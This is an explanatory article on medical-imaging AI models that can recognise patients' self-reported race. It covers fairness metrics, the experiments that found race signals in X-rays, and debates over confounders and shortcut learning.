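# Race recognition from medical images as a fairness problem

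## How a diagnostic model works and how its fairness is measured

Race recognition from medical images is a machine-learning model's ability to predict a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray or other scan. Radiologists are not known to have this ability, but *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that models can predict race with high accuracy. More puzzling, a model can contain race information without being trained to predict race. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found such information in a chest X-ray model trained without race labels, while three radiologists barely beat guessing on the same images. Some researchers see this as a hidden route to discrimination. Others reply that information inside a model need not affect its diagnoses,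 or that some of it belongs there. Understanding the dispute requires knowing what a diagnostic model computes and what people mean when they call its errors unfair.

### From image to decision

Most of the models in this debate are deep neural networks, which turn an image into a diagnosis through a long series of arithmetic steps. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, divide the network into two parts. The larger part, the backbone, transforms the pixel values layer by layer into a shorter list of numbers called the representation. In DenseNet-121, a network design common in chest X-ray research, this list has 1,024 entries. The second part, the prediction layer, multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A model for 14 findings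 computes 14 such scores from the same representation, one for each finding, such as pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) or an enlarged heart.

Developers set the weights by training the network on labelled images. They adjust the weights in small steps so that images with a finding score higher and images without it score lower. Standard training doesn't otherwise restrict what the representation contains, so any traces of race in the pixels can pass into its 1,024 numbers. Researchers call this encoding. Even if a model encodes race, its disease score may not depend on race, because the prediction layer may give the relevant numbers little or no weight.

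To turn a model's score into a decision, someone has to choose a decision threshold, the score at or above which the output counts as positive. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but also raises more false alarms. The same model can therefore have quite different error rates in two hospitals that use different thresholds.

### Where the labels come from

Training takes hundreds of thousands of labelled images, far more than radiologists could annotate by hand for research. The labels usually come from software that processes the reports radiologists wrote during ordinary care. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes one such program. It first searches the report's closing summary for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled. It then uses fixed rules to classify each mention as positive, negative ("no evidence of pulmonary edema") or uncertain ("may represent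 mild interstitial pulmonary edema"). Finally, it combines the mentions of each finding, and one positive mention is enough to label the finding positive. The program assigns the label "No Finding" when it has classified no disease in the report as positive or uncertain, so a sick patient can be labelled healthy in the training data if the radiologist didn't mention the disease.

The labeler agrees well with radiologists who annotated the reports but poorly with radiologists who annotated the images. *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) measured both with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives that the labeler found, and has a maximum of 1. The score was 0.92 on the reports and 0.35 on the images. The 0.35 is a rough estimate because the image test had only 154 studies and the average gives rare findings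 as much weight as common ones, but these limitations are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The "No Finding" label is a separate concern because much of the fairness research relies on it. In *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019), a radiologist checked 687 reports and found that only 38% of the software's "No Finding" labels were correct, compared with 97% of its pleural effusion labels. The low figure is partly due to the sample, which the team had weighted toward disease, so only 30 of the 687 reports were truly clear. About a third of the reports in the full dataset are clear, so the same error rates there would make well over 80% of the "No Finding" labels correct.

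*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that the labels may already contain the biases of clinical care. If radiologists miss a disease more often in one group, the dataset labels the missed patients as healthy, and a model that repeats the mistake is scored as correct.

### The two datasets that record race

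*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses six public chest X-ray collections, only two of which record the patients' race. MIMIC-CXR holds 377,110 images from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, all from patients who came through the emergency department between 2011 and 2016. CheXpert holds 224,316 images of 65,240 patients from Stanford Hospital in California, taken between 2002 and 2017 in inpatient and outpatient centers. In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues could get only sex and age for CheXpert; the 2024 release by Chambon and colleagues includes race, ethnicity and type of insurance.

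Glocker and colleagues worked with the White, Asian and Black patients in both collections. Their sample had the following make-up, counted in scans:

| Group | MIMIC-CXR: share of scans | "No finding" | Pleural effusion | CheXpert: share of scans | "No finding" | Pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 77% | 29% | 27% | 78% | 8% | 41% |
| Asian | 4% | 31% | 27% | 15% | 9% | 42% |
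| Black | 19% | 38% | 16% | 7% | 10% | 33% |

The hospitals differ from each other more than the groups within either hospital do. In both hospitals, Black patients are labeled as having effusions less often and are several years younger on average.

Race in these tables is a social category. Gichoya and colleagues define it as a social, political and legal construct, shaped by both how others see a person and how the person self-identifies, and they warn against confusing it with genetic ancestry. *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (OMB, 2024), the White House budget office's standard for federal data, also describes its categories as "socio-political constructs" that are not defined by biology or genetics. However, the National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) reports no consensus on whether race is "biologically meaningless" or whether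 it should enter medical decisions.

Race records are also inconsistent and incomplete. The Boston hospital records race at each admission, and one patient's entries can conflict. For heart ultrasounds from the same hospital, Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, resolved such conflicts by taking the most frequent entry. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) uses the earliest admission instead, and found an entry for 79% of its MIMIC-CXR patients. In CheXpert, race is listed as "unknown" for 28.2% of patients, according to *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025). Comparisons between racial groups therefore leave out a fifth or more of the patients, and nobody knows whether the missing patients resemble the rest. Hospitals also categorize race differently. *Prediction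 with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) cites a survey that found ten different schemes across 56 US institutions. Feeney and colleagues add that recording only one category per person misrepresents multiracial patients, and that entries meant to be self-reported may not be.

### Counting the errors

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a finding whom the model classifies as positive. The false negative rate is the share of these patients whom it classifies as negative. The false positive rate is the share of people without the finding whom it classifies as positive. All three rates change with the threshold.

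AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means perfect ranking. AUROC does not depend on a decision threshold, so it can be similar for two groups even when the model's error rates differ between them in practice. When Glocker and colleagues tested a model for pleural effusion on MIMIC-CXR, the AUROC was 0.89 for White patients and 0.91 for Black patients. At one shared threshold, however, sensitivity was 84% for White patients and 79% for Black patients, and the false positive rates were 22% and 15%, respectively.

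For the label "no finding", a positive prediction means that the model considers the patient healthy, so a false positive is a sick patient whom the model has missed. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues define their underdiagnosis rate as this false positive rate. They consider underdiagnosis worse than a wrong diagnosis, because a misdiagnosed patient still gets a clinician's attention, whereas a patient whom an automated triage system has cleared goes to the back of the queue. For every other label, a missed patient counts as a false negative. Yang and colleagues therefore compare false positive rates between groups for "no finding" and false negative rates for diseases, which measures the same harm in both cases.

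Two well-known definitions of fairness build on these rates. Both come from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Let Y be the truth (1 for disease, 0 for none), Ŷ the model's call and A the patient's group. Equalized odds requires

A diagnostic model satisfies equalized odds, a fairness criterion, if it has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in two racial groups. This means that P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1, where Ŷ is the model's prediction, A is the patient's racial group, and Y is whether the patient has the disease.

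In words, sick patients have the same chance of a positive call in both groups, and so do healthy patients. Equal opportunity keeps only the condition for y = 1. In the loan example used by Hardt and colleagues, y = 1 means that a customer repays. For a disease label, y = 1 means that a patient is sick, so equal opportunity requires that sick patients have the same chance of detection in both groups. Neither definition requires the same rate of positive calls in each group. Demographic parity, an older requirement, does, so even a perfect model would violate it if the disease were more common in one group.

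A score is calibrated within groups if, in each group separately, it matches the share of patients who have the disease. For example, about 60% of the patients who receive a score of 0.6 should have it. Equalized odds compares the model's calls for patients with the same true condition, while calibration compares the true conditions of patients with the same score. A doctor who has only the score needs calibration, since otherwise the same number would mean one thing for a White patient and another for a Black patient.

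### Why the two kinds of fairness conflict

A hypothetical test has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds exactly. In the first group 27% of patients have the disease, and in the second 16% do, which are the shares of White and Black patients with an effusion in MIMIC-CXR.

The test catches 80% of sick patients and wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones in both groups, but its results mean different things because the disease is more common in the first group. Of 1,000 patients in the first group, 270 are sick, and the test catches 216 of them. It also wrongly flags 146 of the 730 healthy patients, so 216 of its 362 positive results are correct, or about 60%. Of 1,000 patients in the second group, 160 are sick. The test catches 128 of them and wrongly flags 168 of the 840 healthy patients, so 128 of its 296 positive results are correct,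 or about 43%. A patient flagged in the second group is therefore more likely to be healthy than sick. Among patients the test clears, 8.5% are in fact sick in the first group, compared with 4.5% in the second.

Could one repair this by adjusting the second group? An equation from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of risk scores in criminal justice, gives the price. With p for prevalence and PPV for the share of positive calls that are right,

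false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity.

For 60% of the second group's positive calls to be correct at the same sensitivity, its false positive rate would have to fall from 20% to about 10%, which would violate equalized odds. Raising the threshold alone would not achieve this, because it would also lower sensitivity. The model would have to be better at telling sick from healthy patients in that group.

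Chouldechova distinguishes equal PPV at one threshold from calibration across all scores, since a calibrated score can still have different PPVs in two groups at a given threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that calibration also conflicts with equalized odds. If a score is calibrated in a group with prevalence p, the group's average score must equal p. Call the average score of its sick members x and that of its healthy members y. Then p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. Equalized odds requires x and y to be the same in both groups. But given x and y, the equation allows only one value of p, except where x = 1 and y = 0. So either the groups have the same prevalence or the model never errs. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that satisfying both conditions approximately requires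 nearly equal prevalence or nearly perfect prediction.

The conflict also appears in trained models. Among the models that Yang and colleagues trained to predict "no finding", those with smaller gaps in error rate between racial groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration (a correlation of −0.64).

A gap in one measure is therefore weak evidence of a defective model until the prevalence in each group is known. Which measure matters most depends on how the model is used. If software sorts patients into a queue without a doctor, the share of sick people it sends home seems most important, but if a doctor weighs the score against other evidence, calibration matters more. The arithmetic also assumes that the 27% and 16% are correct. They come from report-based labels at one emergency department, and if radiologists there overlooked effusions more often in Black patients, both kinds of measure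 would be inaccurate.

### Why withholding race does not make a model blind to it

Hardt and colleagues reject "fairness through unawareness", which here would mean keeping race out of the model's input, because other features can often predict the omitted attribute. They call such features redundant encodings. A postal code in a loan application is a common example. The proof by Kleinberg and colleagues also assumes a scoring rule with no access to group membership, and the conflict still arises.

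The remedy changes nothing for the usual X-ray disease model, which receives only pixels and so has no race column to delete. Any information about race in the pixels reaches the model along with the signs of disease. The effusion model with false positive rates of 22% and 15% was "unaware" in this sense.

Researchers can't measure a model's fairness across racial groups if the dataset doesn't record patients' race. Feeney and colleagues examined six open collections of heart ultrasounds and found that only one came with usable data on race. They obtained the race data for a second collection and tested a published model for a heart-valve disease on it. Each test set contained four or five scans from Black patients, and the 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy in that group ran from 0 to 100%.

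## The experiments that found race in medical images

By 2021, researchers knew that chest X-ray models made different errors for different racial groups, even though the models received only pixels. Gichoya and colleagues asked whether such models could be recognizing race itself. Most radiologists tacitly assume that a scan doesn't show a patient's race, so they had little reason to expect this. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), a preprint by the same team, described the experiments a year before the journal article. It lists the team's names alphabetically and includes many figures that appear only in the article's supplement.

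### Models with race as their target

The team trained networks to predict self-reported race the same way developers train them to predict disease, except that the label on each chest X-ray was Asian, Black or White. The networks were standard designs, such as ResNet34 and DenseNet-121, from a public software library. Training started from weights learned on everyday photographs, and the team shrank most images to between 224 and 320 pixels on a side. Each patient's images all went into either the training set or the test set, so a model couldn't score well by recognizing patients from the training set.

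The study left out Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded that category in different ways. It also left out groups that were too small to analyze, such as Native Americans. Scans other than chest X-rays included too few Asian patients, so the models for those scans only distinguished Black patients from White patients. The nine collections and the main results follow. "External" marks a test on a collection that was not used to train the model.

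| Collection | Patients | Black patients | AUROC for race |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, chest X-rays | 53,073 | 17% | 0.98–0.99 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | 65,400 | 5% | 0.98 |
| Emory, chest X-rays | 90,518 | 47% | 0.97–0.99 |
| National Lung Cancer Screening Trial, chest CT | 512 | 47% | 0.96 |
| Emory, chest CT | 560 | 72% | 0.87 (external) |
| Stanford, chest CT | 254 | 9% | 0.90 (external) |
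| Emory, mammograms | 27,160 | 50% | 0.81 |
| Emory, neck X-rays | 997 | 25% | 0.91 |
| Digital Hand Atlas, hand X-rays | 691 | 48% | 0.87 |

For chest X-rays, each AUROC measures how well the model separates one group from the other two combined.

The three chest X-ray models also performed well on collections they were not trained on. The team tested each model on the other two collections, separately for each of three racial groups, which gave eighteen scores. Sixteen were between 0.95 and 0.98. The other two, both for Asian patients at Emory, were about 0.91, and Asian patients made up less than 4% of that collection.

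The article's abstract gives scores of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammography, and presents them all as external validation results. However, the 0.96 for CT and the 0.81 for mammography come from held-out patients in the same collections used to train the models. The evidence that race recognition carries over to new hospitals is therefore strong for chest X-rays but weaker for chest CT, where one of the two external collections had only 23 Black patients. The team ran no external tests on images of breasts, necks or hands.

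Ridley's *AI can predict patient demographics from chest x-rays* reports that a group led by Jason Adleberg at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York also predicted ethnicity with high accuracy, using models trained on over 55,000 chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues didn't test radiologists, relying instead on the general view that they can't recognize race from medical images. The *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, a report on how to remove identifying information from medical images, puts radiologists' performance at chance. This is consistent with the later test by Yang and colleagues, in which three radiologists barely beat guessing.

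### An earlier result that disagrees

An earlier study, *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020), predicted race much less well. It used X-rays from 1,296 patients at a large hospital who had developed acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortage of oxygen in the blood. From a single X-ray, its models predicted sex, age and body-mass index with AUROCs of 0.90 or more, but race with an AUROC of only 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.79).

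Chance can't explain a gap that large, since even the top of the interval is far below 0.95. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the training method caused it. According to them, Jabbour and colleagues first trained their network on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert and then adjusted only the final layers on their own patients. The final layers can use only what the earlier layers pass on, and layers trained for another purpose may pass on less of the information about race than about sex or age. The small number of patients may also have mattered, although the hand X-ray model reached 0.87 with 691. Race may also be harder to recognize in chest X-rays of people in respiratory failure. The cause is still unsettled, because Gichoya and colleagues had no access to the hospital's images and Jabbour and colleagues didn't repeat their race experiment on the public collections.

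### Testing the obvious explanations

Racial groups differ on average in some things that an X-ray shows, such as body build, bone density and signs of certain diseases. A model could be using one of these traits to predict race. The team tested this in two ways. For some traits, it tried to predict race from the recorded trait alone, without any image, to see whether that was sufficient. It also controlled for the trait, either by comparing only patients who were alike in it or by erasing it from the images. If the image model can still predict race, the trait isn't necessary. The table combines figures from the article and the preprint.

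| Suspected cue | AUROC from the cue alone | AUROC from images with the cue held constant or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 | 0.89–0.99 |
| Disease labels | 0.52–0.61 | 0.91–0.95 ("no finding" images only) |
| Breast density | 0.54 | 0.76–0.84 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 | not tested |
| Age | not tested | 0.85–0.96 |
| Sex | not tested | 0.91–0.95 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | 0.64–0.65 | not tested |
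| Bone brightness | 0.50 | 0.94–0.96 |

Body-mass index does not explain the image models' performance. It hardly predicts race, and the models work about as well among patients of similar build as they do overall. The team also checked whether hospitals recorded the index more often for one group, but the presence of an entry predicted race at only 0.52.

To test whether disease explains how models recognize race, the team gave three kinds of statistical model all 14 labels that come with each chest X-ray, including the one for support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. None did better than 0.61. This result is less conclusive than it looks, because the labels only record whether a radiologist's report mentioned a finding. They omit its severity, its location and anything the radiologist didn't mention, all of which an image can show. The "no finding" images have a similar weakness, because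 some of those patients were ill.

After training on a version of MIMIC-CXR with an equal distribution of diseases, the model's AUROC for Black patients was 0.75. The article lists this figure, which fits poorly with the others, but doesn't discuss it in the main text. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, and a smaller training set would by itself lower the score, but a drop of about 0.2 is large enough that disease may matter more than the label test suggests.

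To test the role of bone, the team capped the brightness of every pixel at 60% of the maximum, which turned the brightest areas a uniform gray, and trained new models on the resulting images. These models identified race almost as accurately as those trained on the original images. This rules out the brightness of the densest bone as the main sign of race. Bone could still contribute, because the outlines of the ribs and any bone below the cap remained visible, and the team acknowledges that some bone tissue may have been left in the images.

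### How weak cues can add up

According to the abstract, these tests show that race recognition is not due to proxies. In the discussion, the claim is more careful and allows that a combination of features could be partly responsible. A short calculation shows that the more careful claim is right.

Suppose a cue follows a bell curve with the same spread in two groups, and the group averages are *d* standard deviations apart. The AUROC for telling the groups apart by this cue is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a model has *n* independent cues of this strength, the distance between the groups grows to √*n* × *d*. An AUROC of 0.61, the best result for disease labels, corresponds to *d* = 0.40, while an AUROC of 0.97 corresponds to *d* = 2.66, about 6.7 times as large. About 45 (6.7²) independent cues, each as weak as the disease labels, would therefore be enough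 for near-perfect recognition. With cues as weak as body-mass index, it would take about 220.

Real cues overlap, so the true numbers would be higher, but a representation with 1,024 entries can hold a great many cues. When the team combined age, sex, disease and build, it scored no higher than 0.65, which shows that these records together don't account for the image signal. But each record was a coarse summary. Body-mass index, for example, is a single number computed from height and weight, whereas an X-ray also shows where the fat and muscle are.

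### What survives when the image is damaged

Another set of experiments kept the same patients but degraded the images. If a particular kind of degradation had made race recognition collapse, researchers could have inferred where the race information was in the images.

The team first separated coarse structure from fine detail. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that give the general distribution of light and dark to narrow ones that give edges and texture. A low-pass filter keeps the broad waves and blurs the picture, and models trained on these images could still predict race until the blurring was severe. A high-pass filter keeps the narrow waves, leaving faint edges and texture. Models trained on these images could predict race even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. Narrow slices from the middle of the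 range also carried information about race. In MIMIC-CXR, most of the slices reported in the preprint gave an AUROC of at least 0.84 for distinguishing White patients from the rest, compared with 0.94 for complete images.

Shrinking the images had more effect. The AUROC was still at least 0.95 at 160 × 160 pixels, but it fell to between 0.81 and 0.84 at 40 × 40 and between 0.63 and 0.66 at 4 × 4. A 4 × 4 image has only sixteen brightness values, so it can show little more than the rough shape of the body and the overall exposure. These images were about as informative about race as the combined records of age, sex, disease and build, which is perhaps not a coincidence.

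To look for a location, the team divided each chest X-ray into a 3 × 3 grid. Blacking out any one of the nine squares made almost no difference (0.90 or 0.91 each time). This makes it unlikely that the models were reading something like the lettered marker that technicians place in a corner of the image. Next, the team trained models on a single square each:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
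| Top row | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle row | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom row | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

One ninth of the image was nearly sufficient to identify race only when it came from the top row, although the paper says this held in most cases. The signal is widespread but strongest around the shoulders and the base of the neck. Tests that separated the lungs from the surrounding tissue were consistent with this, since the model did better on the surrounding tissue.

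The team tested other kinds of damage by showing degraded images to an existing model, without training new ones. According to the article, added noise lowered the AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. Covering the regions that a heat map had marked as important left it at 0.67 or higher. These results set a minimum for the race information that remains. A model that has only seen clean X-rays may fail on a noisy one because it looks unfamiliar, even if the information is still there. The radiologists who inspected the heat maps found no consistent pattern.

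### What could carry the signal

The experiments show that images of several parts of the body contain information about self-reported race. In chest X-rays, models can still detect this information when the images come from a different hospital than the training images, and no single region of the image, level of detail or recorded patient trait accounts for it. The experiments don't show where the information comes from. It could come from the patients' bodies, the way the hospital takes and processes the image, or the circumstances of care, such as how ill patients are when they are scanned and what equipment is attached to them. More than one of these may contribute.

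The effect appears in images of chests, necks, breasts and hands, which supports an anatomical explanation. These body parts have little in common except that they belong to the same people. Anatomy could explain the effect even though racial categories are social. A model only needs average differences between races, and it can combine many of them, although Gichoya and colleagues point out that there is more genetic variation within races than between them. These differences don't have to be inherited, because diet, work, stress and illness also shape bodies.

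Gichoya and colleagues reasoned that if the signal came from a lifetime of worse conditions, race should be easier to recognize in older patients. They found no appreciable difference between age groups. The preprint shows slightly higher figures for patients aged 60 to 80 than for those aged 20 to 40, but the older group supplied several times as many training images, which is a simpler explanation. The hand X-ray results are also evidence against a gradual effect, because the images came from an atlas made for measuring bone age in children.

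Studies of the eye show how hard it is to isolate a bodily cause for race recognition. The color of the retina varies with pigment, so recognizing race from a color photograph of it is unsurprising. *Not Color Blind* (Coyner, Singh and colleagues, 2021) found that a model could also predict race from black-and-white maps of the retinal blood vessels alone. The vessels themselves may differ between groups, or pigment may affect how well they stand out from the background and therefore which of them appear on the map. Pigment is also not the same as race. *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging* (2025) measured pigment directly from photographs and concluded that ethnicity is not biology.

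### Machines, settings and brightness

The brightness of an X-ray depends on the machine, the voltage, the exposure and the processing software. If hospitals set these differently for different patients, or if racial groups tend to be scanned in different departments, a model can learn to predict race from the settings.

Gichoya and colleagues offer three arguments against this explanation. First, their models worked at other hospitals, whose machines and habits presumably differ. Second, models trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital location could also recognize race. Third, they say that all patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert were imaged in the same places by the same process, "presumably independently of race". This argument is the weakest, since CheXpert combines inpatient and outpatient centers. The other two rule out the possibility that the models only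 recognize particular machines, but not that they rely on habits American hospitals share, such as using a portable machine for patients who can't stand. When the team tested a model on re-digitized copies of the CheXpert images, its performance fell but stayed above chance, so the way an image is captured has some influence.

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, examined brightness on its own. They pooled 298,827 chest X-rays from three American academic health centers and MIMIC-CXR, and counted how many pixels in each image had each of 255 shades of gray. These counts keep the image's mix of light and dark but not where each shade appears. Their best model distinguished Black patients from all others with an AUROC of 0.77. Gichoya and colleagues did no better than guessing when they used average brightness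 levels for different tissues, so the useful information seems to be in the whole distribution of shades rather than in averages.

The 0.77 probably overstates how well the method works, however. The same type of model reached only 0.60 on MIMIC-CXR alone and 0.66 on all the other images together. About 18% of the MIMIC-CXR images come from Black patients, compared with about 40% of the others. A model that can identify an image's collection from its shades can therefore predict race better without detecting anything about the patient, which would explain why the pooled result is better than the result on either part.

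The controlled tests by Burns and colleagues are more informative. They used images from one model of machine and held the voltage and exposure constant. Networks that saw the full images still recognized race with an AUROC of 0.99, the same as without these controls. Pixel counts also predicted race somewhat, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.69, even among male inpatients aged 60 to 80 imaged with the same machine model, voltage and exposure. Networks therefore don't need differences in these settings to recognize race. But Burns and colleagues note that pixel counts also reflect body build, and other things, such as how the patient is positioned, can vary even when voltage and exposure are constant.

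Acquisition settings can still contribute to race recognition without being necessary for it. *RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by William Lotter that found these settings influence race recognition in chest X-rays.

### Traces of care

The RadDiff system describes in words how two large sets of X-rays differ. A language model receives a sample of twenty images from each set, along with machine-written captions, and proposes differences. A second model scores how well each proposal fits the images in the full sets. The best proposals go into the next round, where the system can zoom in on parts of the images.

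To apply this to race, Shen and colleagues trained a classifier on 15,000 chest X-rays, 5,000 each from Asian, Black and White patients, and it was right about 75% of the time. They then used RadDiff to compare the images that the classifier had labeled White with those it had labeled Asian, including only labels given with more than 95% confidence. Many of the differences concerned treatment. In the White set, more of the implanted ports for delivering drugs ended at a particular point near the heart, and breathing tubes often ended about 3.5 cm above where the windpipe divides. In the Asian set, seven of the ten leading differences described normal features, such as well-expanded lungs. Shen and colleagues conclude that race recognition relies largely on non-biological confounders.

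The evidence doesn't support such a general conclusion. The comparison covers only White and Asian patients, and only those for whom a fairly weak classifier gave its most confident predictions. RadDiff can describe only differences that fit the vocabulary of radiology reports, so it would miss a faint texture that radiologists have no word for. Even within that vocabulary, its top answer was correct for 47% of the test pairs the team built to evaluate it. Some of the differences it found, such as large hiatal hernias, are conditions of the patient rather than results of hospital procedure. They may also reflect age, because White patients were on average almost four years older than Asian patients in the version of MIMIC-CXR that Burns and colleagues used, and Shen and colleagues did not match the groups by age.

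A difference between two sets of images does not prove that the classifier relied on it. Showing that it did would require removing the ports and tubes from the images and checking whether recognition gets worse. The results of Gichoya and colleagues suggest that it wouldn't get much worse, at least for stronger models. Their models scored no higher than 0.61 when predicting race from the labels for support devices and every listed disease, and race remained recognizable in filtered images where no tube was visible. RadDiff adds a list of plausible contributors that others can now test.

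Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Black and White*, also argue that confounders mediate the prediction of race from chest X-rays. A confounder here is another variable that differs between racial groups and leaves a trace in the image. This contradicts Gichoya and colleagues less than it seems to, because they rejected only a handful of specific confounders, one at a time and in one combination, and said that they couldn't identify any that explained the result. Since race is a social category, a model must be detecting things that correlate with it, and we don't yet know which.

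Social circumstances may help explain how models recognize race in medical images. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025) trained models to distinguish patients with private insurance from those with public insurance, which in the United States mainly covers people who are poor, disabled or at least 65 years old. They used only frontal images labeled "no finding", without support devices, from patients under 65. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.70 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.68 on CheXpert. When they assigned the insurance labels at random as a check, the AUROC fell to 0.50.

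Race alone does not seem to explain how the models predicted insurance. In the MIMIC-CXR training images, 44% of the scans from White patients and 27% of those from Black patients came from people with private insurance, but age, sex and race together predicted insurance with a score of only 0.59. A model trained only on White patients, which could not have benefited from race, did nearly as well on MIMIC-CXR as one trained on everyone. On CheXpert, the same restriction lowered performance more, with the best score falling to 0.65, although only about 2,500 training images remained.

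Chen and colleagues suggest that the insurance signal may come either from the effects of nutrition, stress and other illnesses on patients' bodies or from differences in how and where hospitals scan patients. They lean toward the first explanation because the result was strongest in a dataset from a single hospital. Using one hospital rules out differences between hospitals, but not between machines or departments within it. As in the race experiments, the signal was spread over the whole image and was somewhat stronger toward the top.

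Insurance can explain only part of race recognition, because insurance and race are loosely linked and the insurance signal is much weaker. A more direct test, which Chen and colleagues did not do, would measure how well a model recognizes race among patients with the same type of insurance. To test the machine's role, Burns and colleagues propose a prospective study that scans all patients on one device with the same configuration and protocol. If race recognition stayed near 0.99 under those conditions, acquisition settings would be unlikely to be the source, but the study still couldn't separate inherited features of the body from those produced by living conditions.

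## The case that race recognition is a danger in itself

Several members of the team that found that models can predict race from medical images see the finding as a warning about diagnostic models in general. They include Judy Gichoya, a radiologist at Emory University, Leo Anthony Celi and Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, and Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari of York University in Canada. Gichoya and colleagues are concerned that models learn to predict race so easily that many diagnostic models probably can do it, which would provide "a direct vector" for the racial disparities that already exist in medicine. They call this "an enormous risk for all model deployments in medical imaging", though they write that the ability to predict race is "itself not the issue of importance".

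### The argument

The strongest version of the argument runs as follows. Networks can easily extract race from many kinds of scan, and their training data come from a health system that has not treated racial groups equally. Training favors any feature that predicts the recorded diagnosis, even if it isn't a sign of disease. Radiologists can't see race in the image, so they can't tell when it has affected the model's output. Any hospital that installs such a model therefore takes on a risk its staff can't observe.

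This argument requires that models trained to detect disease also encode race, not only models trained to predict it. Banerjee and colleagues tested this in the preprint. They trained a network to detect findings in MIMIC-CXR, froze it, and replaced its last layer with a probe, a new layer trained to predict race. The probe's AUROC was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. These scores are lower than those of models trained on race from the start, but much higher than the 0.61 obtained by predicting race from the disease labels alone. The journal article repeats the conclusion, although its main table of experiments omits this test.

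There is at least one exception. Gichoya and colleagues mention that a model Emma Pierson and others designed to grade arthritis from knee X-rays could not identify patients' race. So it is safer to say that many disease models encode race than that all of them do.

The premise about unequal care rests partly on the training labels, which can repeat the mistakes of clinical care. *Artificial intelligence predicts patients’ race from their medical images*, an article from MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science, gives a well-known example from outside imaging. An algorithm that used the cost of care to measure health needs rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients because less money had been spent on the Black patients' care.

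### How race becomes a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Suppose two patients have identical signs of a lung disease on their X-rays, and these signs multiply the odds of disease by 3. The patients belong to different racial groups of equal size. In the training data, 20% of the first patient's group and 10% of the second's have a recorded diagnosis.

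A prevalence of 20% means one sick patient for every four healthy ones. Multiplying these odds by 3 gives three to four, or a 43% chance of disease. In the second group, odds of one to nine become three to nine, or 25%. A model that recognizes race can learn both numbers. A model that doesn't recognize race can use only the combined prevalence of 15%, so it gives both patients a score of 35%. At a decision threshold of 30%, it flags both, while the model that recognizes race flags only the first.

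| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded prevalence in the patient's group | 20% | 10% |
| Score without race recognition | 35% | 35% |
| Score with race recognition | 43% | 25% |
| True risk if the records are right | 43% | 25% |
| True risk if doctors miss half the second group's cases | 43% | 43% |

A model can learn to use race without being instructed to. In standard training, the penalty for each image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. For patients with these signs, the average penalty is 0.645 if every score is 35%, and 0.627 if the scores are 43% or 25% depending on race. Training therefore pushes the model toward using race, but doing so reduces the penalty by only about 3%. Such a small improvement is likely to matter only if the network can learn to recognize race easily, which is why the ease of race recognition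 is so important to the argument.

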